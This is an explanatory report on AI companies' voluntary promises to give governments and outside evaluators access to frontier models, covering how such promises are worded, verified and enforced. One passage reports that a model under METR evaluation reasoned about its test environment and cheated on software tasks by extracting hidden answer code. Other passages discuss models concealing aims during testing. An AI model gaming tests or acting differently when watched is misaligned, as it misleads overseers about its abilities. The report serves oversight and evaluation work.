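# Voluntary promises by AI companies to share their models: how they can be checked and what makes them enforceable

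## What AI developers have promised about access to their models

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems have repeatedly promised to let outsiders examine their models, often before public release. An access promise is a developer's stated intention to let a government body or outside researchers use or examine a model. Most of these promises are voluntary. Some are joint public pledges made at the White House or at international summits. Others are in memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are signed statements of shared intentions that usually have no legal force.

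The promises concern frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, but the exact definition varies by document. The companies that joined the White House pledge of July 2023 limited it to models more powerful than any then released, and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models to be exceeded. Read strictly, the pledge did not cover a new model that only equalled those of rival companies. The companies at the Seoul summit of May 2024 used a wider definition that also includes models that match the most advanced ones. Under the US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, based on a classified test of their hacking ability.

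Outsiders want to test general-purpose models because these can turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody intended. The UK's testing body, AISI, gives priority to misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, where the harm could be very large, and also studies effects on society such as the manipulation of people's beliefs. An evaluator (a person or body that tests a model and does not work for its developer) who finds a problem before release can report it while the developer still has time to add safeguards or hold the model back. That chance is largely gone after release, and if the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. Evaluators therefore want pre-deployment access, meaning access before a model's public release. Outside testing also provides a check that is independent of the developer. Prime Minister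 Rishi Sunak said companies should not "mark their own homework" in the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (November 2023).

### The testers

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of a government team called the Frontier AI Taskforce, on 2 November 2023. Its first job was to have tests ready before the next year's models, including open-source ones, came out, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, in a package that also included a memorandum with the AI company Anthropic, according to ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*.

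The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, and NIST's page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have also been reporting informally to a White House office, according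 to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published on 8 November.

Private evaluators do similar work without official standing, and they depend on developers for access to models. The best known is METR, a research non-profit that specialises in the safety of frontier models. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, name Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test models for Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

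### The White House pledges of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises on 21 July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They committed to "internal and external red-teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it can fail or do harm. Their testing programme would draw on "independent domain experts" for every major public release of a model within scope. Testers were to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, a model's ability to control physical systems or copy itself, and bias and discrimination. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had conducted.

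The companies promised governments much less. They would "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, and would "engage closely" with governments. None promised to give any government a model. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

The companies promised outside testing, but Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that they had not settled whether outside experts would test the version about to go on sale or an earlier one that might still change in training. This matters because a clean result on an early version is weak evidence about a later one.

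Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House was more definite about timing when it announced this round, saying the companies would test their systems "before their release". Independent experts would carry out part of the testing, but each company could decide which experts to use and how much of the testing they would do.

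### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Later disputes about broken promises stem from the second day, so the exact wording of that day's statements matters.

The official record is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the UK as chair of the session. The participants on the government side were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. Those on the industry side were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All of them "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks.

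The participants then acknowledged that developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety testing. They also acknowledged that governments have a growing role in seeing that frontier models "developed within their countries" are evaluated externally, before and after deployment. Most of the companies in the room were American, so that wording applies more to the US government than to the UK's. The participants added that this role did not reduce other governments' duty to protect their own citizens where a model is in use. The UK said that AISI would build its evaluation process in time for the following year's models.

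No company commits in the statement to providing a model to AISI or anyone else, and the statement includes no terms on which models would be tested, how long before release, or how deeply testers could examine them.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, gave a stronger account the same day. He announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". This claim about access is fairly specific, but it came from the prime minister, not the companies. Company leaders also issued statements supporting AISI that day, but none of the statements mentions giving the institute a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to working with the institute, Dario Amodei of Anthropic to "partnering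 closely", and Nick Clegg of Meta to helping with benchmarks.

The stronger account became the accepted one. In May 2024, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* stated as fact that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for pre-deployment testing, and cited a Politico report that three of them had not yet done so. The chair's statement contains no such agreement by any companies. They may well have agreed to this in private, and Sunak's words suggest that they agreed to something. But anyone who accuses a company of breaking its Bletchley promise first has to show that the company made one.

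### Seoul, May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the next joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signatories, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, included for the first time a Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

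The main promise at Seoul was that each company would publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would find intolerable and what it would do on reaching that level. Access to models was a secondary matter, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full text, shows that it was carefully worded. The companies reaffirmed external red-teaming as a current best practice. When assessing risks, they should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, their home governments, or other bodies that those governments "deem appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. The UK government, which hosted the first summit, would therefore have had to qualify as one of the "other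 bodies".

In one new clause, the companies promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models. A company could keep that promise by stating publicly that nobody outside takes part. Still, anyone with internet access can check whether the explanation exists, but not whether a company has kept its promise to consider outside evaluations as appropriate. The companies made an exception for information whose publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share such details with trusted actors, again "as appropriate".

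### Memoranda with single governments

From August 2024 the promises became bilateral, and in the American case more concrete. On 29 August the US institute announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each sets up a framework for the institute "to receive access to major new models" from the company before and after their public release. Unlike the Bletchley promises, these identify the recipient, the developer, what is to be accessed and roughly when. The announcement does not define "major" or specify the timing in days.

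The UK government's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI cover AI's economic uses as well as its risks, and access is a small part of them. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from February, the company and the government agree to continue their research collaboration, through AISI, on the capabilities and security risks of AI, but the text does not mention access to models for testing. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is even looser. It says joint work "may include" a larger partnership with AISI and a new programme for sharing technical information.

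Google DeepMind went further in December. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company agrees to provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". It is unclear who AISI would have priority over, and the phrase does not strictly mean access before release. The company announced a separate research memorandum with AISI on the same day. Isaac and Larter write that the company will share proprietary models and data under this second memorandum, and that it has worked with AISI on testing its most capable models since November 2023. AISI may therefore test a company's models even when the company's public memorandum promises little, but the public cannot hold the company to arrangements that are not published.

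All three British memoranda are expressly voluntary and not legally binding. The Australian Government (2026) later signed a memorandum with Anthropic, on 1 April 2026. It provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and is also not meant to have legal effect.

### The American arrangements of 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluation before and after public release, and for joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives some practical details that the earlier announcements lacked. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" supply a version with the model's refusals and filters reduced or removed. Testers want this because a model that refuses a question about nerve agents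 may still be able to answer it, and a determined user may find a way round the refusal. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of government. They build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

Four weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company that joins can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the company can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. The company and the government would choose those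 partners together. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier draft set the access period at 90 days.

Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that gave the government a single day would still comply with the wording. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order describes an arrangement that developers may enter and is not itself a promise by anyone. It expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

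In the latest pledge, made around the start of October 2026, technology executives agreed with Trump on voluntary standards. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the companies would work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as their designers intended. The auditors would presumably need some access to the systems, but how much is unclear.

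### Promises to researchers, and two questions

AI developers have made promises to researchers as well as to governments. In July 2023 the seven companies at the White House committed to bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find and responsibly disclose weaknesses in their systems. Google DeepMind's British memorandum offers scientists in the UK priority access to its research tools, such as AlphaGenome and the weather model WeatherNext. These promises serve different purposes. A biologist with early access to AlphaGenome has a new research tool but no particular reason to check whether it is safe. Bounty hunters are looking for faults, but they may have no more access than an ordinary customer.

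When the first pledge came out in July 2023, an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The later documents name more recipients and sometimes specify a time, but they still leave open whether anyone can tell if a developer kept its promise, and whether anyone can do something about it if the developer did not.

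## What a promise of access has to specify

A company can break a promise to share its models with outside testers only if the promise specifies which models it covers, which version of each the testers receive, when access starts and how long it lasts, what the testers can do with the model, who they are, and what they may publish. A company that promises only to "share its models" with outside testers can keep its word by letting one tester question an old model for an afternoon. If it has shared nothing so far, it still hasn't broken its word, because the promise has no deadline.

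*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into three parts: the aspect of the model that a developer shares (such as its outputs or training data), the style of access (such as sampling, inspecting or modifying), and the group that receives it. A promise to let government institutes sample a model's outputs specifies all three, but not the time allowed or the terms of publication. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats testing time as a separate matter, along with the non-public information that evaluators receive about a model.

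Kembery and colleagues also urged companies to publish their policies on access. But developers usually grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The US government's voluntary testing framework, finalised in August 2026, was also still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

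### Which models, and which version

The American memoranda of August 2024 use the phrase "major new models" without defining it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and a company could defend calling the second either a major new model or a programming variant of the first. Outsiders also cannot apply the threshold in the executive order of June 2026, because it is classified, and the White House says agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

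The public record of testing does not fill this gap. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* names xAI among the companies that have given METR access, but its list of METR's evaluation reports up to September 2026 includes none on an xAI model. A reader cannot tell whether xAI withheld its new models, METR tested one without publishing a separate report, or the access was for other research.

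A promise tied to public release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. METR tried a different arrangement in early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, whether or not they planned to sell them (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

A promise can name a model but leave unclear which version it covers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run safety tests on checkpoints, intermediate versions of models still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had promised to test versions given extra training for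 misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had run these tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

Companies can promise access to specific versions of a model. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. One sentence in a promise can require access to both, but proving that the tested version is the one being sold is a separate technical problem.

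### When, and for how long

A promise of access "before release" has to specify when access starts and the minimum time it lasts. The American executive order sets only a maximum length, and the negotiations over it were about how long that should be. Some industry officials wanted to cut the draft's 90 days to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

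The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but gave testers only days with o3, a newer and more capable model. This is the best-known evidence that testing periods have shrunk. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed the same account. According to Windows Central, one person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said they had revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. If that is right, a test lasting a few days could have missed them. However, the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI disputed the conclusion. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to gains from automated testing. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it probably helps less with a danger for which nobody has yet written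 a test.

Evaluators' own statements show that the time they get with models before release has varied rather than steadily declined. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. As of January 2026, no company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than that.

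It is hard to establish how much time testers get as of late 2026, because published reports do not always include the testing period. METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions and documents that OpenAI supplied but not the number of days METR had, so readers cannot use it to check a promise about testing time.

More time does not make up for poor access. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, partly because it lacked the access it needed.

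### What the testers can do with the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. An evaluator with black-box access can only send in text and see the tokens drawn. Voluntary audits usually relied on this kind of access when Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) described its limits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Evaluators cannot test every possible input, so the results depend on which questions they think to ask. They also cannot tell the model's own behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

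*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the necessary minimum because they show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since queries can show that a model has an ability by letting the evaluator see the model use it, but are much weaker evidence that an ability is absent.

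A version without safeguards can show whether a model that refuses a question could have answered it. Comparing it with the ordinary version also indicates how much protection the safeguards provide.

Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many models write for themselves before they answer. It helps an evaluator tell whether a model cannot do a task or is not really trying, and it can reveal that the model suspects it is being tested. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. The model also cheated on software tasks, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long people need) that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted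 as success, and METR considered neither number reliable. The scores would have misled an evaluator who did not know how the model had obtained them.

With access to output probabilities, an evaluator can measure rare behaviour that sampling would probably miss. Suppose a model gives a specific dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only query the model needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, because the chance of missing it in *n* attempts is 0.9999 to the power *n*. An evaluator who can obtain the model's probability for each token of the answer can multiply them to calculate how often the answer will occur. This method covers only that exact wording, but it greatly reduces the number of samples needed, which matters when time is short.

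Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the evaluator chooses. Safety training may hide an ability without removing it, and a little extra training can bring it back. Testing the model after fine-tuning therefore gives a better estimate of the most it could do for someone who stole it, or for a customer whom the developer allows to fine-tune it.

The deepest level, white-box access, covers the model's parameters and its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. It also covers gradients, which measure how a small change in one of those numbers would affect the output. Evaluators can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. They can also alter the activations directly, or train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in them.

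Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that conceals an aim during testing can leave exactly the same record of answers as one that has no such aim, so asking more questions will not tell them apart. They cite one experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but they accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle on their own whether a model has a hidden aim. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model.

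The names of the levels are not standard. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data under "grey-box" access, the middle category, whereas Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning only for white-box access and a restricted form of it. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a company that promised grey-box access had to allow fine-tuning. A promise is clearer if it lists the operations themselves. Charnock and colleagues do this in their three proposed packages, which also cover information and time:

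| Package | Access to the model | Information supplied | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, versions without safeguards, visible reasoning | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus output probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning and filter responses | AL1 plus detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
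| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and full access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

The last column is less precise than the others. A developer and a government could agree on everything in AL2 and still disagree about whether a new model was a "significant" jump.

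### Who gets access, and what they may publish

In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not receive new models from the two companies for testing. METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5, produced in partnership with Anthropic, is dated three days earlier. Both events would be consistent with a promise to let "independent evaluators" test new models. Withholding models from AISI would break a promise that named AISI as a tester, but neither company's public memorandum with the British government contains such a promise.

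The right to publish determines whether anyone else learns what the recipient found. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders. It secured better terms for its 2026 study of four companies, which had no power to approve the public report. The companies could still redact non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also leave unannounced before approving the use of their information, so readers don't know whether another company started and withdrew.

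The GPT-5.6 Sol report in June came with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The informal understanding appears to have worked, but nothing in METR's account suggests that METR could have enforced it.

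### Words that empty a promise

Some promises cover all of these matters but still rule nothing out because of a single word or phrase. "May" grants permission, so a company that "may" provide access keeps its promise whether or not it provides any. "As appropriate" imposes a duty but leaves the company to judge when it applies. An outsider could prove a breach only by showing that the company thought access was appropriate and refused it anyway. "Major" leaves open which models are covered until the company has a particular one to include or exclude. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply versions without safeguards, which describes past practice but does not establish what they will do with the next model.

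In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, which made it hard to tell whether they had kept their commitments. Some had also weakened their wording in later editions without a clear justification. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more than its framework requires.

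### Rewriting a vague pledge

The following pledge is invented, but its phrases resemble those in the real documents:

> We will work with governments and independent experts to provide early access to our major new models for safety testing, as appropriate.

Suppose the company gives a university laboratory two days with a checkpoint of its best model and gives AISI nothing. One reader could say that it kept the pledge, since an independent expert had early access. Another could say that it broke the pledge, since no government did and two days is too short for serious testing. Nothing in the text settles the argument. A version that does might read:

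> The company will give the UK AI Security Institute access to each new model for at least 20 consecutive London business days before letting anyone outside the company, other than evaluators, use it. A new model is any set of parameters that the company has not released before. The institute will receive the version intended for release and a second version that does not refuse requests and has no filters. With both, it will be able to read the full reasoning, obtain the probability of each output token and fine-tune on its own data. If the company changes the parameters of the release version, the 20 days start again. The company may shorten the period to five business days, for any reason, up to four times in a calendar year. The institute may publish its findings. The company will see the text ten business days before publication and may remove trade secrets and details that would help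 an attacker, but no conclusions. The institute may state that the company removed something. On the day of release, the company will publish the dates on which access began and ended and state whether it supplied each item listed here.

Suppose AISI receives everything on Monday 1 February 2027. The twentieth business day is Friday 26 February. If the company releases the model on Thursday 25 February, AISI has had only 18 full business days, and the company has broken its pledge unless it uses one of the four shorter periods the pledge allows. Any two people with these dates and a list of the year's earlier releases would reach the same answer.

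The four exceptions give the company the flexibility that "as appropriate" gave it in the first version. It can still release an urgent repair quickly without justifying itself, but outsiders can count how often it does so. The clause on trade secrets still leaves some room for judgement. A company could abuse it, although the institute could then tell the public that the company had removed material.

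### Why companies leave terms open

Security is the most serious objection to a pledge like this. An evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack, or leak a method of getting past the filters. Access to activations and gradients might help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the parameters on their own servers and letting evaluators run tests through a controlled connection. They can also use expiring accounts, log every action and provide secure rooms on their own premises. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

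These are good reasons to write security conditions into a promise, but not to leave out the recipient or the number of days. METR also keeps its evaluation schedules and the developer's identity secret, so outsiders cannot tell during a test whether a company is providing the access it promised. Publishing the dates on the day of release would solve most of this problem without exposing an unreleased model.

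Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and aspects of its design, and evaluators who work with several developers may carry know-how from one to another. METR itself considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for sensitive technical details. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. A company worried about its secrets can promise only query access, which is a weak promise but specific enough that evaluators would know what they were getting.

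The speed of development is a better reason for flexibility. NIST said that CAISI's agreements of May 2026 were drafted to allow a rapid response to advances in AI. A definition based on today's products soon goes out of date, and a model can change a lot during a 20-day test. One possible solution is to tie the promise to the calendar, so that it doesn't depend on product names or release plans. METR's study, for example, examined whatever internal models were the most capable between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. Periodic testing cannot replace testing before release, though, because a company could launch a dangerous model the day after one round ended and months before the next.

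Outside testing also takes staff time and can delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden. They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already accept outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence, because most of those assessments involved limited access and little time.

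Companies may also prefer vague promises because precise ones are easier to break, though they are less likely to give this reason. A company that makes a precise promise takes a risk that its vaguer rivals avoid. Stelling and colleagues accepted that some discretion may be practical while the technology is so uncertain. But they calculated that a company that adopted its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Their criteria cover risk management in general, not only access, but the result suggests that companies could make much firmer commitments than they usually do.

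## Who can tell whether a promise was kept

Outsiders may be unable to check even a promise that specifies every detail. If a company promised AISI 20 business days with each new model and allowed it only 18, both would know, but the public would not. Economists who study contracts would call this breach observable, because the parties can see it. They would call it verifiable only if someone could also prove it to an outsider, such as a court or the public.

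### Seeing a breach and proving it

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) models two firms that do business with each other. The firms sign a contract, and each manager then invests effort in the relationship. Each can later see what the other did but cannot prove it to a third party, so the contract cannot reward effort or punish the lack of it.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. If the contract requires pure coal but does not define purity, the mine may be within its rights to deliver coal with a high ash content. More precise wording would solve that problem, but it would not help if the plant wanted to tie the price to the mine's costs, because the plant may know those costs and still be unable to prove them in court.

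In theory, a contract can make the parties reveal what they both know. Hart describes a scheme by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole in which the mine announces its cost and the plant may challenge the figure. If the plant challenges it, the mine pays a large fine to a third party and must then choose whether to sell at a price halfway between the announced cost and the lower cost the plant alleges. If the mine agrees to sell, it must have exaggerated its cost, since it would otherwise lose money on the sale, and the plant collects the fine. If the mine refuses, the plant pays a fine instead. Both sides then do best by being honest, but Hart knows of nobody who has used such a scheme. It also depends on using a sale to find out whether the mine lied, and there is no obvious equivalent for a company that denies having withheld a model.

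The recipient of a promise usually knows the most about whether the company kept it. If a company promised AISI every new model before release, AISI will learn of a breach by launch day at the latest, when a model it has never seen goes on sale. But if the promise does not name a recipient, a breach may be invisible to everyone outside the company. For example, a company could break a promise to use "independent experts" without any expert knowing, because an evaluator who was not invited to test a model cannot tell whether the company invited someone else.

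The public knows only what the company, the recipient or a journalist reveals. For example, the press reported in 2024 and 2026 that AISI lacked access to some companies' models.

A court can find out more than the public can, because it can order a company to hand over emails and require its staff to testify under oath. But someone must first bring a case about a legal duty, and most access promises do not create one. Proof also depends on what records exist. In a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, Google DeepMind said that it does not log evaluators' inputs and outputs during testing before release. This keeps the evaluators' test questions private, but it also leaves no detailed record of what they were able to do. A company could avoid this problem by recording when each evaluator connected and to which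 version, without storing the questions.

### Why outsiders rarely find out

Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published a report it promised, but if it withholds a model from testers, there may be no evidence to find, not even a written refusal. The lack of a test report is only weak evidence that the company withheld the model, because there can be innocent reasons for it. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

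Outsiders also cannot ask about a model they do not know exists. Companies use new models internally before selling them. At least one company in the survey said external safety tests finished only after it had deployed its model broadly among its own staff, while another said its tests finished before that point. The public usually knows only the release date, not when the company could first have given testers the model.

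A recipient that sees a company break its promise may not be free to say so. OpenAI's testers can publish results from tests they run on the public version of a model, but results from before release are covered by a non-disclosure agreement or need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also has the final say over its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, as Google DeepMind does over its own model reports. A tester whose agreement covers only test results can still reveal that it had no access, but it probably cannot if the agreement also covers the existence of unreleased models.

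According to OpenAI, the testers CAISI and AISI also prefer to keep the full findings of some of their tests private. One company in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) said that it used outside organisations for evaluation but preferred not to identify them, so outsiders can't check the claim by asking those organisations.

### Why a tester may not complain

Evaluators also face a problem that economists call hold-up. Once Hart's power plant has been built next to the mine, bringing coal from anywhere else would be expensive, so the mine can demand better terms whenever the contract leaves something open. Similarly, an evaluator hires specialists and designs tests on the assumption that a few companies will keep supplying their unreleased models, but usually none of them is obliged to supply the next one. If the evaluator complains publicly that it had two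 days with a model instead of the promised 20, it may get no time with the next.

The recipient of a model has a conflict of interest, because it is the best witness to a breach but also has the most to lose by reporting one. A tester with poor access might reasonably decide not to complain, because it may still discover something dangerous and consider that more important. Government testers may also be reluctant to criticize companies because their ministers often want the same companies to invest in the country.

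Some evaluators also depend on developers for money. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, but says it checks their independence and does not tie payment to their conclusions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no financial ties with CAISI, AISI or METR, and that none of them depended on it commercially to a material degree. For Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio, it said only that they had no governance ties to the company. OpenAI also gives testers free use of its models when they need it, which it does not consider a financial incentive. Paying for skilled work is reasonable, and refusing payment would not remove the conflict, because an unpaid tester still relies on the developer for access to its next model.

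It is hard to know how often testers keep quiet for this reason, because withheld complaints leave no evidence. Testers do sometimes criticise the terms they get. For example, METR warned about the limits of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol even though it was working under an agreement with OpenAI.

Hart notes that a power plant can protect itself by locating the same distance from several mines. Evaluators do something similar by working with several developers, so that no single company can put them out of business. But this protection is limited, because an evaluator that loses access to OpenAI's models cannot learn what it needs to know about them by testing Google's.

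### What the public evidence shows

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to check the White House pledges from outside. The researchers scored 16 companies, the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the pledge, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

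The average score was 53%, although the abstract of the published version gives 52%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple had the lowest, 13.3%, but it had also had only five months to act. The companies did much worse on some of the indicators closest to outside access than on describing their products:

| Indicator | Companies with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
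|---|---|
| Reporting what the model can do | 16 |
| Sharing non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Reporting safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with governments | 2 |

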